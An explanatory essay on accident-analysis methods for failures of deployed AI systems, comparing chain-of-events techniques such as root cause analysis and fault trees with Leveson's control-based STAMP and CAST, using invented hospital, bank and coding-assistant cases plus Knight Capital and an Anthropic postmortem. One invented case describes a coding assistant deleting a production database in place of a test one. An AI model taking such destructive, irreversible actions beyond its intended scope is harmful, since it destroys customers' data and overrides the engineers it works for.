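# Accident analysis methods for failures of deployed AI systems

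## What investigators of a failed AI system have to explain

Accident analysis is the practice of working out how an accident happened and what would make a repeat less likely. In *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, Wong and Pawlicki (2025) trace its models from the factory safety of the 1930s to the industrial disasters of the 1980s, including Chernobyl. Hospitals adopted a family of procedures called root cause analysis (RCA) in the 1990s, and software companies write their own reviews, called postmortems, after a service fails. AI systems are now used in all these places. They estimate which patients are deteriorating, help decide who gets a loan, and write and run code. When one of them contributes to harm, investigators tend to use methods designed for pilots, nurses and machinery. Those methods fall into two broad schools, one that reconstructs a chain of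 events and one that examines the controls on a system.

### Incidents and their causes

An incident is an event in which a system in use caused harm (an accident) or nearly did (a near miss). For example, a triage program that puts a stroke patient at the back of the queue causes an accident if the delay harms the patient, and a near miss if a nurse notices in time.

Official usage is less settled. The OECD's policy paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI incident" for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential harm. The AI Incident Database also counts near harms as incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare such definitions across databases and laws, but leave open whether one model harming many people counts as one incident or many. The line between harm and near harm matters less to someone looking for causes.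 Wong and Pawlicki use "incident" and "accident" interchangeably because they think the difference has no bearing on how the event arose.

A contributory factor is a condition, decision or event that helped to bring an incident about, and "cause" in this field usually means no more than that. A root cause is a contributory factor far enough back that removing it should prevent a whole class of incidents, not only the one under study. The singular term has misled some practitioners. Wong and Pawlicki describe people searching for a single cause or a handful of them, a habit common enough to be called "root cause seduction".

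### Causes, blame and filing

Finding causes, assigning blame, and classifying incidents in a database are different jobs, but people often expect one document to do all three.

To prevent a repeat, an investigator has to look past a person's mistake to whatever made it likely. Assigning blame means deciding who must answer for the harm, and the law often stops before it reaches those earlier causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists the ways Anglo-American courts do this. If a second person freely and intentionally does something that brings the harm about, the first wrongdoer generally escapes liability, even if the harm would not have happened without the earlier act. Failing to prevent a harm usually brings no liability unless the person had a special duty to act. If a company's safety team followed these rules after an intruder hijacked its coding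 tool, it would learn very little about how the intruder got in.

Aviation has tried to separate explaining accidents from assigning blame through its definitions. The rules for investigators from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, define both "causes" and "contributing factors" and state that identifying either implies no fault or liability. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, doubts that this works. In *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), it complains that journalists often read only the paragraph headed "causes" in a report that can run to hundreds of pages. It wants investigators to write "contributing factors" instead. The federation has a stake in the matter because such paragraphs tend to blame pilots, but several national authorities, including Australia's and Brazil's, already avoid the word "causes".

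Incident databases need labels so that people can count and compare incidents. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, acknowledge that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of an AI incident, so their scheme for the AI Incident Database combines public reports with expert inference. Annotators label the system's goal, its technology and its technical failure (for example "concept drift", where conditions no longer match the model's training data), and mark each label as "known" or "potential". The first 41 incidents averaged 3.78 technical failure causes each, and just over half of all labels were only "potential". Such a label is a reasonable hypothesis about the machine, but it doesn't explain, for example, why a hospital relied on the machine or why nobody noticed the problem for a month.

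### Between the output and the harm

Some AI incidents involve a mistake by the AI, but an output harms nobody until someone or something acts on it. Whether that happens depends on people, other software, procedures and incentives. The cases that follow are invented.

A hospital program re-estimates every patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, once an hour. One night the feed of laboratory results stalls and the program treats the missing values as normal, so a woman who is getting worse still has a green marker on the ward screen. The nurse has eleven patients and sees those marked red first. Nurses on this ward used to check every patient by hand every four hours, but managers ended those rounds when the program arrived in the spring. The program can page the on-call doctor when its data stop coming in, but the hospital had turned paging off after too many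 false alarms, and the on-call post was empty that night. The woman ends up in intensive care.

The hospital's patient safety team will investigate, often with RCA, to find changes the hospital can make itself to the rounds, the staffing or the screen. A health regulator investigating the same night wants to know whether the product is also unsafe on other wards, and whether the manufacturer must correct or withdraw it.

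A bank's model may compute what its builders intended and still do harm. Suppose a data supplier changes its code for seasonal businesses, and the bank's credit model treats the new code as missing income and rejects sound applicants along a stretch of coast. Loan officers can overrule the model but seldom do, because each override requires a written justification and the bank pays them by the number of files they close. Complaints accumulate with a customer-service team that has no way to contact the people who run the model. The bank's risk function (staff who monitor the firm's exposures independently of those who earn its revenue) will want to know what the fault cost and which check should have caught it. A financial supervisor, the public authority that oversees the bank, is more likely to ask whether the bank broke its obligations, what it owes the rejected applicants, and whether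 other lenders buy the same data.

A coding assistant with access to live systems leaves people less time to step in. An engineer asks it to clear old data from a test database. Its credentials also open the production database, which customers use and which has nearly the same name, and the assistant deletes that one instead. The engineer approved the deletion in a confirmation prompt that appears forty times a day. The newest usable backup is nine days old. The company's engineers write the postmortem, and they want to restore the service and close the gap that allowed the deletion. The AI developer wants to know whether its model makes this mistake for other customers, and whether to change the model's training or the safeguards around it.

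Neither the company nor the developer holds all the evidence, because the company cannot inspect the training and the developer may never see the permissions or the backup schedule. More generally, Sidhu and colleagues write that the signs of an AI incident are scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the firms that build on a model, and that no single party sees all of them. Automatic monitoring does not solve this problem either. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

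The backup was nine days old, which helps explain why so much work was lost. If it had been made that morning, the same deletion would have destroyed perhaps an hour's work, so the assistant's action alone cannot explain the size of the loss. The model's behavior still belongs in the explanation, because a better model might have noticed the two similar names and asked about them.

### What makes something a cause

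Investigators rely heavily on the counterfactual test, in which they ask whether the harm would still have occurred if a given event had not. Lawyers call it the "but-for" test. The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea its best-known form in 1973. On his account, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), if *c* and *e* are distinct events that both occurred, then *e* causally depends on *c* if and only if *e* would not have occurred had *c* not occurred. To judge this, one imagines a world without *c* that is otherwise as much like the actual one as possible, normally keeping the past the same up to the moment of *c*.

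It helps to hold the past fixed when asking what would have happened if the nurse had gone to the woman first. The proper comparison keeps the same ward and the same eleven patients and changes only the nurse's choice. An investigator who reasons that she would have made that choice only on a better-staffed ward can easily credit it with everything that better staffing would have brought.

In the sepsis case, many factors pass the test, including the stalled feed, the rule for missing values, the end of the manual rounds and the order in which the nurse made her visits. It is normal for many factors to pass. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) attributed several recent disasters to large numbers of factors coming together, each necessary but none sufficient on its own. The test does not rank the factors that pass it.

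Testing whether a change to one factor would have prevented the harm fails when more than one factor was enough to cause it. Suppose a patient went unseen because a hospital had turned paging off and had no doctor on call. Fixing either problem alone would not have helped, since a page needs a doctor to receive it and a doctor on call needs a page. The test therefore identifies neither factor as a cause, yet the hospital would be plainly foolish to leave both as they were. Investigators can avoid this error by testing factors in combination as well as singly. Legal practice is a poor guide here. Courts hold each of two wrongdoers liable when either one's act would have been enough to cause the harm, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they mostly hold neither liable when the two failures are omissions.

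Philosophers discuss a related puzzle about two assassins. A shoots a dictator, while B stands ready beside her and holds his fire only because he sees A pull the trigger. The dictator would have died even without A, so his death does not depend on what she did. Lewis's answer was to trace dependence link by link. The death depends on A's bullet in mid-flight, since by then B has stood down, and the bullet depends on A. These links form a chain from A to the death that does not include B.

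That is the right verdict on who killed the dictator, but a safety investigator also has to find hazards that played no part in the accident. Suppose a scheduled clean-up script contained the same confusion of names and would have deleted the production database an hour after the assistant did. The script did not cause the loss, but a company that repairs only the assistant will still lose its data the next time the script runs. Australian investigators would have a term for the script, which IFALPA gives as "other factors that increase risk".

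Many factors only change the probability of a failure. A model that picks its words partly at random may mishandle a request once and handle it well the next nine times. For such cases Lewis loosened his definition, so that *c* counts as a cause of *e* if *e* would have been much less likely without it. ICAO's definition of a contributing factor is similar but doesn't require a large difference. It includes anything whose absence would have reduced the probability of the accident or made the consequences less severe. An investigator who applies that wording literally will list far more factors than one who requires a large difference. How sure the investigator must be is also disputed. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) also defines contributing factors counterfactually, and its *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* acknowledges that critics have objected to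 the agency's standard of proof.

### Where to stop

Each cause of an accident has causes of its own. Managers ended the manual rounds to save money, the board wanted savings because the hospital's funding had fallen, and that fall might be traced back to an election. Lewis took causation to be transitive, meaning that a cause of a cause is also a cause of the result. Some philosophers disagree, but if he is right, there is no logical point at which to stop tracing causes. Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, held that finding the causes of an accident after the fact depends on a pragmatic stop rule. The investigator stops for practical reasons, although there are nearly always more causes to find.

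Investigators stop looking for earlier causes for different reasons. They may run out of evidence, reach something the organisation can change, or find that the explanation starts to feel familiar. Wong and Pawlicki report that hospital reviews quite often stop at a human error. The current procedure of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, requires investigators to look further back. They must assume that every human error has a preceding cause, and they may not name a breach of procedure as a root cause.

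Institutional boundaries also act as stopping rules. The hospital's team will probably stop at the program's handling of missing values, because it cannot rewrite the program. The manufacturer will probably stop at the hospital's decision to end the rounds, because it cannot staff a ward. Both may get every fact right and still list different causes. Anyone comparing methods has to account for this, since one method can seem to go deeper than another merely because its users stopped later.

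### Events or controls

The two schools disagree about which kind of search finds more of what matters. A chain-of-events method explains an incident as a sequence or tree of events, each leading to the next, and RCA is the form that hospitals know best. Critics, including the engineer Nancy Leveson in *Engineering a Safer World*, object that the choice of events is subjective and that the method can miss conditions affecting the whole system. Her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. Investigators who use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), the method built on it, ask which controls fell short and why. Defenders of event tracing can answer that a careful RCA also extends well beyond the front line, and Wong and Pawlicki grant that event-based techniques can be effective at identifying causes.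 They also report that healthcare comparisons on ordinary hospital incidents have found more causal factors with CAST. Whether this favors CAST depends on what "more" means. It could mean a longer list, but the method with the longest list might prevent the fewest accidents, and an investigator can lengthen a list by entering "tired, new to the ward and short of time" as three factors instead of one. It could also mean more kinds of factor, more factors that made a difference, or more that somebody could act on before the next incident.

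## Reconstructing the chain of events

A chain-of-events investigation starts from the harm, which nobody disputes, and works backwards. Its practitioners argue that every accident happens in one particular way, and that investigators who don't know which way are guessing when they recommend repairs. Each link in the chain is also a point at which somebody could have prevented the harm. AI regulators have begun to use the same vocabulary. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked for the "chain of events" behind an incident and for a root cause analysis. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) pointed out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the EU had not yet explained how to conduct such an analysis or what information to base it on. Older industries had developed several methods for doing so long before.

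### Timelines and five whys

Nearly all of these methods begin with a timeline. The investigator lists the events in order and notes when each one happened, who or what acted, and which record proves it. For the deleted production database, the list might begin at 14:02 with the engineer's request to the coding assistant, which is preserved in the chat history. At 14:03 the assistant proposes the deletion, and four seconds later the engineer approves it. The short gap suggests that the engineer didn't read the prompt. A careful timeline also separates what people knew at the time from what they learned later, and shows where records are missing.

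A timeline gives the order of events without explaining them. The simplest way to explain them is the five whys, a technique associated with Toyota's factories. The investigator asks why the harm happened, then asks why of each answer until they reach something worth changing. Five is only a rule of thumb. Suppose a company lost its customers' data because an AI assistant deleted the production database. The assistant could delete it because its credentials gave access to that database as well as the test one. The credentials were that broad because the company gives every tool the full permissions of the engineer who installs it. That rule remains because nobody has revised it since the time when such tools could only suggest code. The company can now revise the rule, which is better than telling engineers to be careful.

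The weakness of the five whys is that each question gets only one answer. Another engineer might answer the first question with "the newest backup was nine days old" and, four whys later, reach the storage budget. Both chains are correct, but neither leads to the other. A team that uses only the five whys will tend to find the cause its first answer leads to.

### Fault trees

A fault tree is a branching diagram of the ways a failure could occur. The analyst writes the failure at the top, writes the failures that could cause it underneath, and then does the same for each of those. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough to cause the one above, and an AND gate joins failures that must all occur. The failures at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down further, are called basic events.

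Fault trees were used in planning before they were used in investigation. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that it discouraged the agency from quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the US nuclear regulator issued a fault tree handbook in 1981. A fault tree can include human and software errors as well as hardware failures, according to NASA's handbook.

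Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, illustrate the gates with a canal lock in Utrecht that an operator opens for migrating fish. The operator can watch an underwater camera, and members of the public watching online can ring a doorbell when they see fish. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both miss the fish. With *E*, *P* and *O* for those three failures, the lock fails exactly when

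*E* ∨ (*P* ∧ *O*)

is true, where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". A set of basic events that is enough to bring about the top failure is a cut set. It is a minimal cut set if no smaller part of it would be enough. The lock has two of these, {*E*} and {*P*, *O*}. A set with a single member is a warning to the designer, since one failure can then defeat the whole system.

The invented sepsis case from the previous section gives a slightly larger tree:

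- The woman gets worse and nobody treats her in time (AND)
  - The ward screen shows her as stable (AND)
    - The feed of laboratory results stalls
    - The program treats missing values as normal
  - Nobody checks her by hand, because managers ended the four-hourly rounds
  - No doctor receives a warning (OR)
    - The hospital has turned paging off
    - The on-call post is empty

This tree also has two minimal cut sets. Both contain the stalled feed, the rule for missing values and the end of the rounds. One adds the disabled paging and the other adds the empty post. Repairing any of the three shared failures would have blocked both routes to the harm, while turning the paging back on would have left the second route open.

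The tree also includes both the paging and the empty post, although testing one factor at a time would rule out both as causes. A formal result supports including them. Caltais and colleagues applied computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation, which defines when one event caused another in a particular case. They proved that under two of the theory's three versions, every event in every minimal cut set that actually occurred counts as a cause. All five basic events occurred that night, so all five are causes.

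A designer's fault tree shows every way a system could fail, so an investigator who inherits one has to remove the branches that the evidence rules out. The tree's yes-or-no logic is also a poor fit for some contributing factors. The nurse had eleven patients that night, which made her less likely to reach the woman, but her workload was not a failure that either happened or didn't. An analyst can add "nurse does not reach her in time" as a basic event, but that label leaves out the reasons.

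### Hospital reviews and software postmortems

Hospitals use these tools as part of a longer procedure, which begins with choosing which events to analyze, since a formal root cause analysis (RCA) takes a good deal of staff time. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required RCA since 1997 for what it calls sentinel events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a primer on PSNet, the US government's patient safety website, says a shorter review may be enough for other events.

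The next step is to reconstruct what happened from records and interviews. A team from several professions then reviews the sequence. To explain how the harm happened, the team looks for active errors, which people make in direct contact with the system. In the sepsis case, the nurse passing over a deteriorating patient would be one. The team also looks for latent errors, the hidden problems that already existed before that night, such as the empty on-call post, to explain why the harm happened. PSNet lists the kinds of factor that can lie behind latent errors, including some far removed from direct patient care. In one of its examples, a patient taking blood thinners bled badly after a vaccine was injected into the muscle, at a hospital that had been under regulatory pressure to raise its vaccination rate.

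The team finishes by writing an action plan. A usable plan states who will make each change, by what date, and how the hospital will know whether it worked. The sepsis team might ask the manufacturer to show missing data in grey instead of green, and ask the hospital to restore the manual rounds until then. The National Patient Safety Foundation, an American charity, has proposed calling the procedure RCA², for "root cause analysis and action", to stress that a review should end in changes.

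Software companies do something similar, but less formally. After restoring the service, engineers write down how many customers the failure affected, the timeline, the causes, how the company noticed, and a list of repairs with an owner for each. Many companies call these reports blameless postmortems. They describe what people did and why it seemed reasonable at the time. Nobody faces punishment for what the reports reveal, because engineers who expect punishment leave out details that investigators need. A blameless account of the deleted database would focus on the prompt that appeared forty times a day much more than on the engineer's lapse of attention.

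Even when a review avoids blaming people, reviewers are still under pressure to find a single culprit. According to a software engineer's essay, *My favorite developer productivity research method that nobody uses*, managers want one individual to be accountable for the follow-up work, so reviewers have an incentive to name a "root cause service", a single piece of software with an owner. The engineer thinks that incidents in complex systems come from unexpected interactions between components, and that nobody owns those interactions. If that is right, a review that blames no one can still lead to repairs in the wrong place.

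### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after a botched software deployment on August 1, 2012. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out its findings in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them. The system at fault followed rules written by programmers and did not learn from data, so the case shows how the method handles fast automation but little about how it handles machine learning.

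Knight's order router, called SMARS, split each customer order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to trading venues. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 the company moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already obtained. Power Peg relied on that count to stop at the right point, but nobody retested the function after the move. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program and reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers.

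When the market opened on August 1, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for customer orders that Knight had already filled. The router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made things worse because the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

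Asking the obvious "why" at each step leads to the technician. Knight lost the money because its router flooded the market with orders. The router did so because an old function, Power Peg, ran without its counter. Power Peg ran because one server lacked the new code, which a technician had failed to install on it. An investigator could stop there and recommend deleting Power Peg, installing the missing code and reminding staff to take care. This account would be accurate, and the first two fixes would be worth making that day.

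The SEC also traced the accident to weaknesses in Knight's controls. Nobody noticed the missed server because Knight did not require a second technician to check the deployment and had no written procedure for such a check. A single bad server could build up billions of dollars in unwanted positions because nothing compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. The shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Its main monitoring screen did not display the limits, so staff watching it had to know them already. When compliance staff reviewed Knight's controls the year before, they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

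Two of the findings do not belong to any single chain of events. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The other finding concerns an incident in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system, but the SEC faulted the company for limiting itself to "changes designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

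In the order, the SEC supports several of these findings with counterfactuals. It judged that a written procedure for double-checking the deployment "could have" averted the events, as could a procedure for acting on the emails. A rule requiring retesting in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter seven years before the events. These claims are modest and plausible, and an engineer could check the last one by running the old code.

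The SEC, though, was enforcing its market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls on the orders they send and to review those controls regularly. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Because of the rule, SEC staff knew which missing checks to look for. Somebody following the same events without it might well have stopped at the eighth server, so the SEC's order does not prove that patient questioning always gets this far.

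### Three faults at once in Claude

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude language models began to complain that the models' answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three separate faults in the software that runs the models.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 5 | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model start going to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affects about 0.8% of its requests. |
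| August 25 | A misconfiguration makes some servers insert wildly unlikely text, such as Thai characters in an English answer. |
| August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both) | New code for choosing the next word exposes a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The likeliest word sometimes disappears from the choices. |
| August 29 | A routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic sends many more requests to the wrong servers. |
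| August 31 | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers. |
| September 2 | Anthropic reverses the misconfiguration. |
| September 4 | Anthropic deploys a fix for the routing and removes the new word-choosing code from its Haiku 3.5 model. |
| September 12 | Anthropic removes that code from Opus 3 as well. |

A timeline is very useful for this kind of problem. The complaints looked like one vague decline, and they contradicted one another because each fault affected different models at different rates. A user's requests also tended to go to the same server, so one person could get bad answers all day while a colleague noticed nothing. The dates show that complaints spiked on August 29 after a change that enlarged a fault already 24 days old, rather than introducing a new one. Customers could check a little of this against Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025),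 a status page with dated notices, where the company reported the Opus 3 problem on September 12.

The history of the compiler bug goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely word, and they added a workaround. The following August they concluded that the root cause was a mismatch in numerical precision. They were right about the mismatch, but they thought it was the only problem, so they fixed it and removed the workaround. Nobody had realised that the workaround was also hiding, and protecting against, a second bug in a shortcut the software used to find the most likely words quickly.

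Anthropic also explained why it took weeks to find the faults. Its quality tests were noisy and missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to a routine traffic change. The company promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the live service and better debugging tools.

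All three promises are for things engineers will build. The postmortem doesn't say who could have stopped further deployments as complaints mounted, or who decided, and on what evidence, that it was safe to remove the workaround. It also doesn't explain why the company came to rely on tests that missed problems its customers could see. Anthropic may have asked these questions privately. Companies also use public postmortems to reassure customers, and this one firmly denies that the company ever reduces quality because of demand, which outsiders cannot verify. The case is also limited as evidence about AI failures, because all three faults lay in the ordinary software around the models, where engineers could find and reverse them, rather than in what the models had learned from data.

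### Fault trees drafted by language models

Few AI incidents will get a review as detailed as Knight's or Anthropic's, because detailed reviews take time and most incidents come to light through press reports. *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) proposed a less laborious approach, in which language models read incident reports and infer possible causes. Sidhu and colleagues describe the work as a demonstration of fault-tree analysis on AI safety incidents. Mylius hoped to collect causes across many past incidents, and potentially imagined future ones. People could then use them to decide which risks to reduce first, provided they took the method's shortcomings into account.

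The source material limits the analysis. A newspaper story about the sepsis case would mention the AI and perhaps the nurse, but probably not the on-call roster. If the model adds an empty post to the tree anyway, that addition is a guess based on what usually goes wrong in hospitals. It may be worth investigating, but it is not yet a finding about that night.

Language models can also get the logic wrong when they are given all the facts. Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024), in *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, gave GPT-4 short descriptions of four engineered systems and asked it for fault trees, running each case 15 to 20 times. One description covered an aircraft's cabin air supply, which needed both of its air conditioning packs to work, so the failure of either pack should have been modelled with an OR gate. GPT-4 always used an AND gate, even though its commentary correctly described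 both packs as necessary. It made the opposite error with two gas sensors, and it never included the emergency brake as a further backup in the aircraft braking system.

Such errors matter in an incident review. If the tree for the sepsis case had an AND gate above the paging and the empty post, the hospital would conclude that fixing either one was enough. Clegg and colleagues typically needed five to ten attempts to correct a tree, and sometimes finished it by hand. Most users in their research group still preferred this to starting from nothing. The corrections went well as long as the analyst already had a confident understanding of the system, but people often lack that understanding after an AI incident.

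GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may not make these mistakes, but researchers still keep people involved. For *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models trace malfunctions, experts wrote three fault trees by hand and had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft the rest. Experts then reviewed the drafts, and the final set contained 126 trees. *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026) also proposes using language models for fault trees but rejects having them generate a complete tree.

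Models do better at the simpler job of sorting incidents into categories. Mylius himself took up this job in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), which describes a tool that labels incidents by type of risk and severity of harm. A pilot in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. One set of labels recorded the stage of the AI's life from which the harm stemmed and whether anyone had intended it. On those labels, every model agreed with the experts' final, joint answer more often than the experts had initially agreed with each other. The sample was small, and even a perfect score would not test the gates, because a label such as "after deployment, unintentional" does not connect one failure to another.

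### What chains do well and where they stop

The best argument for reconstructing events is that people can act on the result immediately. Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but they removed the suspect code from that model because they had a plausible chain of events and removing the code had little downside. They did not first have to work out why the company's tests were weak. Knight's engineers needed a correct chain within minutes, but they acted on a wrong one and spread the failure to more servers.

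Claims about events are also easy to check. A second investigator can confirm whether the eighth server had the new code. Anthropic's engineers reduced the compiler bug to a short program that reproduced it and sent the program to the people who had written the faulty routine. A program that reproduces the failure is about the strongest evidence of a cause that an investigator can have. Nobody can check a finding such as "management paid too little attention to quality" in these ways, even when it is true.

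An investigator can often do all this without access to senior management. The company that lost its database can learn from its own logs what permissions the assistant had, which command it ran and when the engineer approved it. One person could do that in an afternoon, without asking the directors about their budget or the AI developer for its records. For an outsider or a junior engineer inside the company, this may be the only investigation available.

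The same reliance on records explains why chains of events stop at the nearest person or component, which is the most common objection to them. Logs record what happened, so they have no entry for a second technician who was never assigned to check a deployment, or for a review that nobody thought to hold. An investigator who works backwards through the logs will therefore keep finding the technician who missed a server or the program that misread a value, and each looks like an explanation.

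Practitioners of RCA reply that this describes the method done badly. Looking for latent errors is a central part of the procedure, and PSNet describes a well-known case in which it worked. A hospital performed a heart procedure on the wrong patient, whose name was similar to the intended patient's. The review identified 17 distinct errors, although it would have been easy to blame the nurse who sent the patient along without a consent form. The cardiology department had built its own scheduling system, which identified patients by name and not by record number. A neurosurgery resident suspected the mistake but did not challenge the cardiologists, because the procedure had reached a delicate moment. The hospital responded with systematic changes. PSNet also mentions a proposal to rename the method "systems analysis", since serious harm often requires several weaknesses to line up, as in the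 "Swiss cheese" model of accidents.

The reply rebuts the claim that RCA cannot find causes beyond the front line, but it gives up much of what made chains attractive. A server log would not have shown why the resident kept quiet. Reviews that go this far take considerable time, and the safety experts whose views PSNet summarises want trained specialist teams and the active involvement of an organisation's leaders. The SEC learned what Knight's compliance reviews had overlooked because a regulator can demand a firm's internal documents. A customer with only its own logs could not have traced the causes nearly as far.

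## Asking which controls were inadequate

The SEC could identify the checks that Knight Capital never made because it had a rule to compare the company against. Most investigators have no such rule, and under STAMP they write their own. They state what must hold for the system to be safe, then ask who or what was supposed to keep it true and why that didn't work. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), which introduced STAMP, calls such a requirement a safety constraint and makes it the model's basic concept, in place of the event.

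An analyst finds the constraints by starting from what people want to avoid. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as any outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death or a leak of sensitive data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind or the location of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. The constraint forbids the hazard, which here means that the plant must not release radioactive material.

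In the invented sepsis case, the loss is the harm to the woman and the hazard is a deteriorating patient whom nobody treats. The constraint is that the ward must treat deteriorating patients in time. Leveson and Thomas also allow constraints that apply when prevention fails. In this case, one might be that somebody must notice within the hour if the ward has missed such a patient.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

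Leveson's standard example is a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. Its programmers had instructions to make it sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if anything went wrong in the plant. The computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

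Every component, including the software, did what its specification required, so more reliable parts would not have helped. The missing constraint was that water must flow whenever catalyst does. For the programmers, this means the software must always open the water valve first.

A fault tree could represent this accident by putting the frozen controls, the fresh catalyst and the low flow of water under an AND gate. But Leveson complains that analysts who search for failures seldom think of such a combination. She has seen many fault trees with a box labeled "Software Fails". That label would be false here, and the programmers would learn nothing from it.

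Leveson and Thomas describe an accident of this kind. A rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device disabled the cars when they rode the local ferries with their engines off, and the ferries came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

Safety, unlike reliability, therefore depends on where and how people use a component. Leveson's *Safety-III*, a paper on healthcare, compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is far more dangerous in the mall. Similarly, a program that accurately predicts patients' medical costs may be harmless in a finance department but dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets care.

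### Control structures and process models

A control structure is a diagram of who or what controls what in a system, with commands going down and feedback coming up. Each controller, human or machine, needs four things: a goal, a way to affect what it controls, a model of how that thing works and what state it is in, and a way to detect changes in that state. Leveson calls the model a process model. It may need only one or two variables, as for a thermostat, or a very large number, as for air traffic control.

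On the sepsis ward, the nurse's goal was to reach the patients who were getting worse. Her process model was her belief about which patients those were, and she updated it from the screen. The screen showed the woman in green, so the nurse's model was wrong, but her choice of whom to see first was sensible given that model. The program's process model was also wrong, because it treated missing laboratory results as normal. An investigator would also ask what the managers believed when they ended the manual rounds, including whether they knew that paging was disabled.

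Feedback can mislead a controller even when every instrument works. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, the control panel indicated that a valve had moved when it hadn't. The designers had wired the signal to show that power had reached the valve, and the operators reasonably took it to show the valve's position.

Leveson argues that software can be critical to safety even if it only advises people, though developers sometimes claim otherwise. Her reason is that a program that tells a nurse which patient to see first controls the ward indirectly, and needs an accurate process model to do so. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually find the process model in the program's variables. It is harder to say what would count as the process model in a system that learned from data.

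Managers, regulators and legislators are controllers as well. Leveson draws two linked hierarchies, one for the people who develop a system and one for those who operate it. A manufacturer has to tell its customers how it assumed they would use the product, and the customers have to report how it performs. Both links matter a great deal when a hospital buys an AI system from a company whose developers never observe it in use on the wards.

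### How control goes wrong

Besides CAST, STAMP has produced STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding hazards before an accident happens. Both use much the same list of ways in which control can be inadequate. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, worked through many of them at a workshop with an example from Google. An engineer there has to decide whether to roll back a faulty release, meaning to return a live service to its previous version. Most of these examples are theirs:

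- **A needed action is missing.** The engineer doesn't roll back while the new version is harming customers.
- **The controller takes an unsafe action.** The engineer rolls back to a version with a security hole.
- **The timing is wrong.** The engineer rolls back only after the new version has corrupted customers' data.
- **The duration is wrong.** The engineer stops the rollback before it finishes, so some customers still get the faulty version.
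- **The process model is false.** The engineer sees the errors but believes that customers are unaffected, because none has complained.
- **Feedback is missing.** The monitoring system is down, or it watches a part of the service that the fault doesn't touch.
- **Controllers conflict.** Two people order different rollbacks, and one order overrides the other.

A correct command can also have no effect. The engineer may order the rollback during a freeze that blocks all changes to the live service, or the old version may need a database that no longer exists.

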